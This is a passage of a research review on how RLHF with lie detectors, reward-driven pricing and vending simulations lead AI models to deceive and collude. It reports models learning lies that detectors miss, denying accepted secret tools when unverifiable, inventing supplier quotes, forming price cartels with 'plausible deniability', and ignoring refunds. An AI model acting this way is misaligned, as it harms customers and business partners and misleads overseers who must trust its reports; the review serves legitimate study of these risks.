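Cundy and Gleave used a formula to simulate the raters. If the detector missed a lie, a low-cost rater preferred it to the truth 73% of the time. If the detector flagged the lie, an expert reviewed it and preferred it only about 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave fitted a reward model to these choices and trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with GRPO. They also trained models with direct preference optimization, which learns only from the fixed pairs. They then used GPT-4o to judge how many of the trained models'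 replies were deceptive.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimization | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception jumped to more than 85% of the trained model's replies once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. With direct preference optimization, deception increased gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

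The 75% threshold is surprisingly high. If a detector catches a share t of lies, a lie beats the truth in this share of comparisons:

0.73 × (1 − t) + 0.12 × t

Lies win fewer than half of comparisons once the detector catches about 38% of them. When it catches 75%, lies win only 27% of comparisons, so a model that could not distinguish between lies would do best to be honest. GRPO produced a deceptive model because the detector's misses had a pattern. The reward model could learn which kinds of lie the detector missed, and the model being trained could try out replies until it found that kind. Direct preference optimization did not let the model try out replies in this way, and the model's rate of deception stayed close to the rate at which lies won overall.

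The lies also became subtler. Cundy and Gleave checked all the models with one fixed detector, which caught more lies from those trained with the weakest detectors. Training with a somewhat better detector, still below the threshold, made the lies harder to detect but did not make the models honest. This fits displacement, though the detectors did not cause the lying, since the cheap raters would have rewarded lies even without a detector.

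Staying close to an honest starting model helped, as in the programming example. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from that model brought deception close to zero, while a weak one produced about 90% undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave think this is because the data then contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

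The drift penalty may not protect written reasoning in the same way. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to take shortcuts that their instructions forbade. The model trained without a drift penalty reasoned openly about its shortcuts, while the model trained with one took shortcuts that its reasoning did not reflect. The penalty may have kept the wording of the reasoning close to that of a well-behaved model while the reward changed what the model did, but two runs are too few to settle this.

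### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with model size among their small models, and they expected larger reward models to learn more quickly what a detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, holding the amount of drift roughly equal. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend was clear when the detector caught at least 80% of lies and doubtful below that, and few runs used the largest model.

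When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap raters' preference for undetected lies. But larger models also lied less at the start of reinforcement learning, which offset this. In most experiments, a model's initial honesty mattered about as much as what the reward model had learned.

One reply in seven contained an undetected lie, which is still a lot for a detector that catches 99% of lies. This may be partly because the simulated experts chose a flagged lie 12% of the time, and the models learned to imitate the chosen replies, including the lies, before reinforcement learning. More careful experts might therefore reduce the number of undetected lies.

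Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that lowers the score of flagged replies without expert review. It produced about as much honesty as the original. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10 to 20%.

False alarms are the bigger practical problem. A detector trained on the same kind of data as the model flagged fewer than 3% of truthful replies while catching 90% of lies, for all but the smallest models. A detector trained on a different collection flagged more than 30% of truthful replies from Qwen models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are lies. Such a detector would flag 90 lies and 270 truthful replies, so experts would spend three-quarters of their time checking truthful replies. In the cheaper version, training would penalise those truthful replies too.

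The follow-up gives an example directly relevant to soft deception. An activist asks an assistant whether preparations for a protest are going well. The assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. A model trained with a detector that caught 60% of lies replied that everything was in good shape, and the detector flagged it. A model trained with a detector that caught 80% warned her about police patrols and counter-protesters but did not mention the leak. The detector gave this reply a lower lie score than a third model's fully honest answer. The reply leaves her as badly informed about the leak as the first one does, and its useful warnings make it look candid.

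It is a single example, and the study does not count omissions separately. Cundy and Gleave define deception as contradicting the facts in the conversation, so their results are mainly about lies that someone with the background facts could check. Every comparison also paired a truthful reply with a deceptive one. In ordinary preference data, where answers differ in many other ways, the reward model might have more trouble learning which lies go undetected, but also more trouble learning that honesty is rewarded.

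### From automated graders to human raters

None of these training runs used human raters. Automated graders penalised the reasoning, and the lie-detector studies used a formula in place of human raters. The lie-detector studies are still closer to RLHF, because the simulated raters' choices reached the model only through a reward model. Human raters rarely see a model's private reasoning, so their ratings are unlikely to put direct pressure on it.

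The importance of systematic mistakes carries over best. If people overlook lies at random, they catch each kind about equally often, and a model gains little by switching from one kind to another. Different people have different blind spots, which should help.

But people also share some blind spots. For example, the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment caught a far smaller share of the factual errors in authoritative answers than in cautious ones. A reward model can learn this pattern, and penalising the errors that raters catch would then favour a confident tone as much as accuracy. The 75% threshold does not transfer to people, because it depends on how strongly the simulated raters preferred undetected lies, and on the data and training method used.

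Automated graders can also keep up with a model as it changes, because they can score every attempt in a long training run. A reward model has to be updated with new human ratings, which help only if the raters recognise misbehaviour that has become subtler. Williams and colleagues' AI filter often missed the booking assistant's switch from false confirmations to discouragement, and a person who saw only the conversation would also have found little to object to.

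For harms that eventually come to light, collecting ratings after the outcome is known makes both the lie and its subtler replacement easier to catch. For other harms, developers need a separate check that plays no part in training, such as the hidden tests in the programming experiments. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an extra monitor out of training for this reason. Their detector showed some promise in that role, since many of the lies that fell below its threshold still scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms.

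## Price collusion in experiments with pricing algorithms

Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high when given only a record of past prices and a reward for profit, with no rater, reward model or monitor. Experiments with them therefore provide a baseline for judging how much human feedback contributes to collusion by AI models.

### Two sellers that learn from profit alone

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, the sellers set their prices at the same time, and each customer buys one of the products or neither.

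The competitive price in this market is about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge, is about 1.92. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) later reused the market. In that paper's units, each seller earns 22.29 per period at the competitive price and 33.75 at the monopoly price.

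Calvano and colleagues measure collusion by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means sellers earn the competitive profit, and a gain of 1 means they earn the full monopoly profit. For example, sellers earning an average of 27.19 have a profit gain of (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or 0.43.

High prices are hard to sustain because each seller can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. If both charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, the demand formula implies that its profit rises to about 41 for that period, while its rival's falls to about 20. The cut is profitable overall unless the rival's response costs the seller that made it more than it gained.

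Each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each choice is likely to be. The rows are the possible pairs of prices from the previous period, and the columns are the prices the seller could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for next period)

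Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to future profits. The algorithms first chose prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They started with no information about the market, had no instructions to collude and could not exchange messages. Over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, their average profit gain was 85%.

### What happens after a price cut

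High prices alone don't prove collusion, since they could also come from algorithms that have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and then let both algorithms set prices as they had learned to.

When both sellers had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases returned to the old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the long-run profit of the seller that made it by 3 to 4% on average. After a small cut, both sellers went even lower in the next period, which makes sense as a punishment but would be strange if prices were simply drifting back to normal.

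The researchers also removed the conditions that punishment requires. Sellers without a memory of past prices could not respond to a rival's price cut, and the prospect of a response could not deter sellers that gave no weight to future profits. In both cases, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

### Slow learning, few sellers and poor optimisation

At an intermediate exploration setting, the algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Prices started rising much earlier, and a company could train its algorithm in a simulation first. But strategies learned with one rival did not transfer well to another. When the researchers paired trained algorithms with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

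Adding sellers weakened collusion without ending it. The profit gain was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

A more basic objection is that the algorithms may have optimised badly. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews studies in which too little exploration produced prices that merely looked collusive. It also cites work showing that prices can depend on whether an algorithm learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. Calvano and colleagues answer the objection well for their own algorithms. In about half of the runs, each seller's pricing was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average sellers gave up only 0.2% of their potential payoff. More exploration also tended to raise the profit gain, up to a point. These results don't cover algorithms of other designs, so the experiment is best read as proof that profit-seeking can lead to tacit collusion,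 not as evidence of how often it does so in practice.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations don't announce that they use such software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such changes occurred within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

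Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from head office. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of them, summarised the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by about 15%. In places with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher when every station had adopted than when none had, and they did not rise when only some had. In the fully automated markets, stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

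Better demand forecasting would not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors, and those margins did not rise. But the evidence is indirect, because nobody observed the software itself. Competing stations may also have used the same supplier. A supplier that pooled its customers' data could coordinate their prices, which would be closer to an organised cartel than to tacit collusion.

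### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without long training in the market. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 periods. Each model received its production cost, up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was also an AI model.

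The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the model should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. With the second set, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. The first set led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. Under either set, the models' responses affirmed in 20 trials out of 20 that a lower price sells more, so the instructions did not need to mention undercutting.

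Avoidance of price wars seems to explain part of the difference. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a warning against price wars, and had it set prices again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, while notes recommending undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are real but small, at about 5% of the monopoly markup.

The evidence of punishment is weaker than for the Q-learning sellers, because it comes from ordinary play rather than forced price cuts. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a rival's price that was lower by 0.10 was associated with a price cut of only about 0.01 in the next period.

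In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profitability instructions. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits averaged 27.19, which corresponds to the profit gain of 0.43 calculated earlier. If two sellers had both charged exactly 1.79 throughout, their profit gain would have been almost 0.9. The models evidently lost much of this potential gain, perhaps because they charged different prices from each other or went above the monopoly price.

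### Markets with different models

Competing businesses may use models from different companies. Lee tested the cheapest models from four developers in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each combination of models had 20 runs of 200 periods. The table shows some of the results for the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices had almost stopped changing.

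| Models running the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The figure for GPT is negative because its prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. It is not a sign of fierce competition.

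Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the single-model average, but most differences for particular pairs were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise found that sellers running models of different sizes could still collude, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

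Lee's results also revive the objection about poor optimisation. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods and then mostly froze. After that, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. If three sellers hold the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. Retaliation was so rare that a seller could probably have gained from such a cut, though most of the undercutting in the experiment may have been too slight to provoke a response. Customers pay too much either way, but prices that stay high because no seller tries a lower one are not collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term.

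### Attempts to bring prices down

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market, using the same two sets of instructions as Fish and colleagues. One was a warning in the prompt that the market was monitored. Another reduced a seller's reported profit by the damages it could expect to pay for overcharging, without explaining the deduction. The third added a seller that set random prices around 1.47.

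| Remedy | Average price, profitability instructions | Average price, undercutting instructions | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Extra seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The ranking of the remedies is tentative because each average comes from only seven runs. Garra's collusion index is based on prices, while Calvano and colleagues' is based on profits, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. Two sellers that both charged 1.73 would score 0.57 on the price index but about 0.78 on the profit index.

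Other tests of simple instructions gave conflicting results. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices were much lower when the prompt told the models to avoid collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested sellers that choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that test, but outside enforcement did. The damages in Garra's experiment changed what high prices earned, so they worked without the models knowing the rule.

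### What a rater would see

A rater can tell little about collusion from a single price. In these experiments, a price of 1.47 is competitive when there are two sellers but well above the competitive level when there are four.

A rater who judged each pricing decision separately could miss collusion even with the full price history. The cut from 1.78 to 1.54 that punishes a rival appears to benefit customers, but it helps keep prices high for the rest of the year. Emails proposing a cartel, which released models have sent in simulated vending businesses, are much easier to spot.

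In Lee's experiment, words such as "collude" or "collusion" appeared in the models' private notes for 34% of DeepSeek's decisions, 23% of Gemini's and 21% of Claude's, but only 0.1% of GPT's. The notes are unreliable evidence of collusion, however, because DeepSeek sellers described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs that ended near the competitive level. Penalising the words could also remove them from the notes without changing the prices, as happened with talk of shortcuts in Google's accidental experiment.

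What models say about pricing is much easier for raters to judge. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. In two of three preliminary runs, Claude 2.1 refused to keep setting prices because it might manipulate them or take advantage of consumers, even though it was the only seller and so had nobody to collude with.

A test for collusion has to examine the pricing strategy over time. Calvano and colleagues suggest competition authorities could demand a company's algorithm and run it in a simulated copy of its market. Before release, a developer could run the same kind of simulation, force a price cut and observe the response.

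### The missing comparison with RLHF

The Q-learning experiments show that tacit collusion can arise without human feedback, from rewarding profit alone. The high prices largely disappeared when the algorithms gave no weight to future profits. These results fit the missing-penalty route, in which something other than ratings rewards the harm. But the experiments had no raters, so they didn't test whether raters would overlook the collusion. That part of the explanation relies on the difficulty of recognising collusion from a single price.

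The language-model experiments are a less direct test of whether training leads to collusion, because the prompt told the sellers to pursue profit and their earnings did not change the underlying model. GPT-4 had already been through RLHF, which did not prevent it from charging high prices. It may have learned to avoid price wars from business writing before RLHF, or raters may have preferred cautious advice. Fish and colleagues do not establish the cause.

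A pricing assistant could in principle learn to collude directly from human feedback. Its ratings would usually come from the seller, who gains from high prices, rather than from the customers who pay them. None of these studies trained a model on such ratings.

A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that put the same model into the same market before and after RLHF. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes closest. It compares ordinary and fine-tuned GPT-4o in Calvano and colleagues' market, but it used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, so it cannot isolate the effect of ratings.

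The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run, because Tulu and OLMo, the small models that Zhu and colleagues used to study persuasive explanations, have published versions from before and after preference training. Researchers could give each version the same instructions and compare the profit gains. An early version might follow instructions too poorly to set sensible prices, so they would first need to check that it can find the best price when it has no competitor, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4.

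## Deception and collusion by released models in simulated businesses

Most of the sellers in those pricing experiments could influence each other only through their prices. An AI model that runs a business can also email competitors, haggle with suppliers and ignore customers who want refunds. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, observes how released models handle such choices in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In its June 2026 account of Claude Fable 5, the company suggested that a model's limits depend on how detectable a behaviour is.

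### A year in the vending business

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the simulation, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco that costs $2 a day. The run ends early if the model misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. The model finds suppliers on the internet, orders from them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and unhappy customers may write in at any time to demand refunds. A run covers one simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

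Under the instructions, profit is the model's primary goal and only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Lying or joining a cartel therefore lowers the score only if it loses the model money in the simulation.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They may trade and cooperate, but each has its own score. In a July 2026 round, they emailed each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The pressure to make a profit can be stronger than in the single-seller version. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's part in the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Arena instructions that threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Sellers in some runs have had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, but the score still counts only money.

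The models do not learn from their earnings in these runs. The simulation shows how a finished model behaves when it is asked to maximise profit and nobody effectively punishes misconduct, but it can't show which part of the model's training produced that behaviour.

### What Claude Fable 5 did

Andon Labs first ran Fable 5 in five Arena games against Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, but GPT-5.5 never did.

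Andon Labs ran 24 more simulations because five games are a small sample. These simulations are probably the source of its headline result, that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other sellers as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. Opus 4.8 formed no cartel in two-thirds of its runs. If each email carried the same independent chance of starting a cartel, sending six times as many would have reduced that share to (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. Emails in the same run are not independent, but the calculation shows that volume alone could explain the whole gap. There is better evidence that Fable 5 was more inclined to collude, since its coordination emails were more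 than twice as common even after Andon Labs adjusted for the total number of emails.

Fable 5 also misled suppliers, falsely telling one that "a competing distributor" had quoted a lower price. It planned to turn a struggling competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It still finished the Arena games behind both of its rivals.

In its written reasoning early in one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered a price agreement with a competitor called Owen. It wrote that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability", and that the worst that could happen was that Owen would ignore the proposal. Andon Labs saw more of this rationalising in Fable 5 than in any other model it had tested.

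Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs did not consider insurance fraud worse than lying and price-fixing, and thought several of the things Fable 5 refused to do were more benign than things it did. This mismatch led to the speculative suggestion about detectability, though Andon Labs cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

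### Does detectability explain where it stopped?

The suggestion contrasts tacit collusion and soft deception, which are hard to flag, with outright fraud, which is easier. But most of the collusion that Andon Labs described was explicit. Unlike the pricing algorithms, Fable 5 emailed proposals to fix prices, and anyone who read one could see what was wrong with it.

The other behaviours are easier or harder to detect depending on what a rater can read. The table compares a rater who sees one outgoing message with a rater who has the full record, including the model's reasoning. The entries for insurance fraud describe a typical false claim.

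| Behaviour | Did Fable 5 do it? | What a rater could see in one message | What a rater could find in the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing to fix prices by email | Yes | The proposal | The proposal and the prices that followed |
| Inventing a rival supplier's quote | Yes | Nothing wrong | No such quote in the inbox |
| Refusing a cartel, then matching rivals' prices | It planned to | A proper refusal | The plan to match prices |
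| Insurance fraud | No | Usually nothing wrong | No such loss in the accounts |

The third row comes from NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, which describes Fable 5 turning down a cartel in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. This is the closest any of these models came to tacit collusion. But competitors often match each other's prices, and this is collusive only if it helps keep prices up.

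If Fable 5 had learned to avoid whatever raters could see, it should have avoided the emailed proposals before anything else. An invented quote and a false insurance claim are both untrue statements to another business, and a rater needs the same kind of record to expose either one, so how easily a rater could detect them doesn't explain why Fable 5 would make one and not the other.

How easily the victim can detect the deception explains the pattern better. Insurers investigate claims, while a supplier can rarely demand to see a competitor's quote. A model could have learned this difference from ordinary writing about business and crime, without any human ratings. Such writing also presents bluffing over a price as normal and insurance fraud as a crime, which could produce the same boundary even if the chance of detection had no effect on the model's behaviour.

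Fraud may come up more often in safety training than cartels or invented quotes. A model trained to refuse anything called fraud would refuse it here, whatever the chance of detection. An attempt to talk a model into fraud may also look like a test. The label can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal before pursuing it, though it then gave the agreement a more respectable name.

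Fable 5 was often aware that it was in a simulation. In one case it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated too. This awareness helps explain why it misbehaved at all, but it doesn't explain why it made an exception for insurance fraud, which also hurts nobody in a simulation.

The phrase "plausible deniability" best supports the detectability reading among Fable 5's own words, because it concerns how the agreement would look to someone else. But the worst outcome Fable 5 named was an unanswered email, not an investigation.

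Opus 4.8 wrote more directly about being caught. In an example from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considered whether another seller would report it for collusion, noted that the simulation had a reporting tool, and decided that the rules did not forbid "tacit price coordination". It then emailed its agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. In another case, it declined to collude because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs concluded that fear of consequences held the model back more than ethics did, and its *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) described the model as "Scared of getting caught". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had written that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

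These passages suggest that Opus 4.8's behaviour depended on the chance of detection, but its reasoning included at least two considerations: whether anyone would report it and whether the rules allowed what it was doing. Separating their effects requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other fixed.

The published account of Fable 5 also doesn't trace its behaviour to human ratings. Andon Labs' more general explanation is that models misbehave when their training environment rewards it, and then find ways not to think of themselves as bad. Those rewards could include human ratings, automatic scores or simulated profits. Outsiders can't easily separate their effects, because they have no version of the model from before RLHF.

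### What refusals of secret tools depend on

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) ran a more controlled study of whether models would accept a means of colluding if offered one. They placed models in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and may lie about them, and only the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river.

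One player was offered either a secret channel for messaging a partner or a secret hint about strategy. The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. A player who accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty.

Ten of the 12 models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the language about unfairness but kept the tools the same, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. These two models accepted harmless tools in only 0 to 37% of cases, so they were not just agreeing to anything described in neutral language. Explicitly mentioning ethical concerns cut acceptance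 among the larger models to between 0 and 16%.

This supports the idea that Fable 5's refusal of fraud depended on how the act was described. A model that refuses to do something described as unfair may agree to do it when it is described differently, and someone who wants the model to collude has no reason to describe collusion as unfair.

The tools also changed how models played. In Liar's Bar, small open models challenged 97.6% of the time without the message channel and 30.7% of the time with it, and their average score tripled. About three-quarters of their messages contained promises not to challenge each other. A rater who read the messages would spot the arrangement immediately, but one who saw only the cards would have to detect it by noticing that two players had stopped challenging each other.

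Another experiment is close to the test for detection-conditional behaviour described at the start, in which only some runs mention an auditor. Zeng and Rudzicz told GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 that an outside evaluator either could or could not inspect their decision about whether to accept the tool. The prompts in each pair differed only in the words "can" and "cannot", and both stated that the evaluator's ability to inspect the decision did not affect the rules or rewards. The table shows the cases in which this difference changed the acceptance rate, with each percentage based on 50 trials.

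| Model and description of the tool | Channel, evaluator can inspect | Channel, evaluator cannot inspect | Hint, evaluator can inspect | Hint, evaluator cannot inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unfair | 0% | 4% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-5.5, unfair | 0% | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| Opus 5, unfair | 20% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5, neutral | 82% | 100% | 22% | 78% |

Acceptance was lower under inspection in seven of the 16 comparisons across all models, tools and descriptions, and the same in the other nine. Several of the differences are small, though, and Opus 5's results depended heavily on minor details of the prompt. Its 20% in the table means that it accepted every time in one of the five versions and never in the other four.

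The description of the tool often mattered more than the chance of detection. Both OpenAI models accepted every neutral offer whether or not the evaluator could inspect it. One of them, GPT-5.5, had refused every cartel in Fable 5's Arena games. Sonnet 5 accepted every neutral offer when the prompt didn't mention an evaluator, but refused every offer when it did, even if the evaluator couldn't see the decision. It seems to have responded to the mention of an evaluator rather than to the chance of detection.

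### Denying what nobody can check

Zeng and Rudzicz then tested whether the models would admit, when asked, that they had accepted a collusive tool. They used 114 cases in which a model had accepted one that was described neutrally. The observer could check the record in some versions of the test but had only the model's word in others.

When the observer couldn't check, Sonnet 5 always denied having accepted the tool. GPT-5.5 denied it in up to 47% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in up to 40%, depending on the tool and on whether the model would lose points if its acceptance were established. When the observer could check, the OpenAI models never denied it, and Sonnet 5 did so only in a few cases involving the hint and a penalty. Opus 5 never denied it in either condition.

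Whether the observer could check the answer mattered much more than the penalty, which did not consistently make denials more common. GPT-5.5's denial rate for the secret channel fell from 47% without a penalty to 13% with one. The results are the best evidence so far that some released models lie more when a lie is harder to check, though the models tested did not include the one that prompted Andon Labs' suggestion.

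The models may have had different reasons for these denials. The OpenAI models denied accepting collusive tools but never denied accepting fair ones, which looks like hiding something they treated as wrong. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so its denials were not specific to misconduct.

It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond these games. A vending business offers subtler cues than the mention of an evaluator, such as whether a supplier keeps its old emails. Zeng and Rudzicz also tested only finished models, so their experiment can't show whether human ratings taught the models to respond this way.

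### Earlier and later models

Andon Labs has tested successive models in its vending simulations, and their conduct has not steadily improved or worsened. The table summarises the main reports from 2026.

| Model | Month | Price collusion | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organised a cartel | Invented quotes and avoided refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices, but less often than earlier models | None found |
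| Claude Fable 5 | June | Proposed every cartel in five games | Invented a quote |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Proposed or joined agreements, then broke 11 | Invented quotes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | Broke two agreements |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | September | None | All three deceived suppliers |

According to Claude World, a site that summarised Andon Labs' report, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you" while also buying from others. The supplier cut its price by 40%. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a cartel. In its review of the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

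Opus 4.8 may have a better conduct record partly because it was worse at running the business. Andon Labs reported that it paid about twice the prices Opus 4.7 negotiated and sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. But a model can succeed without misconduct, as GPT-5.5 did when it beat Fable 5 without agreeing to any cartels. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 had taken part in some, though it quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer.

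The July games show that these cartels can be unstable. All the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so a model can win a lot of business by giving up one cent of its 65-cent margin. A model that makes such a promise without meaning to keep it deceives its rivals, but its customers pay slightly less than if it kept the promise.

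Opus 5 broke the most agreements. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reported that it abandoned one with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. This silence was a soft form of deception by omission. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors.

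Opus 5's treatment of refunds counts against the idea that its limits depend only on how detectable a harm is. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Customers can easily tell when their refund requests are ignored. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty, so its choice in that case depended on whether anyone would punish the behaviour rather than on whether anyone would notice it.

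In September, none of the three models that Andon Labs tested colluded, but its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes new ways of cheating suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

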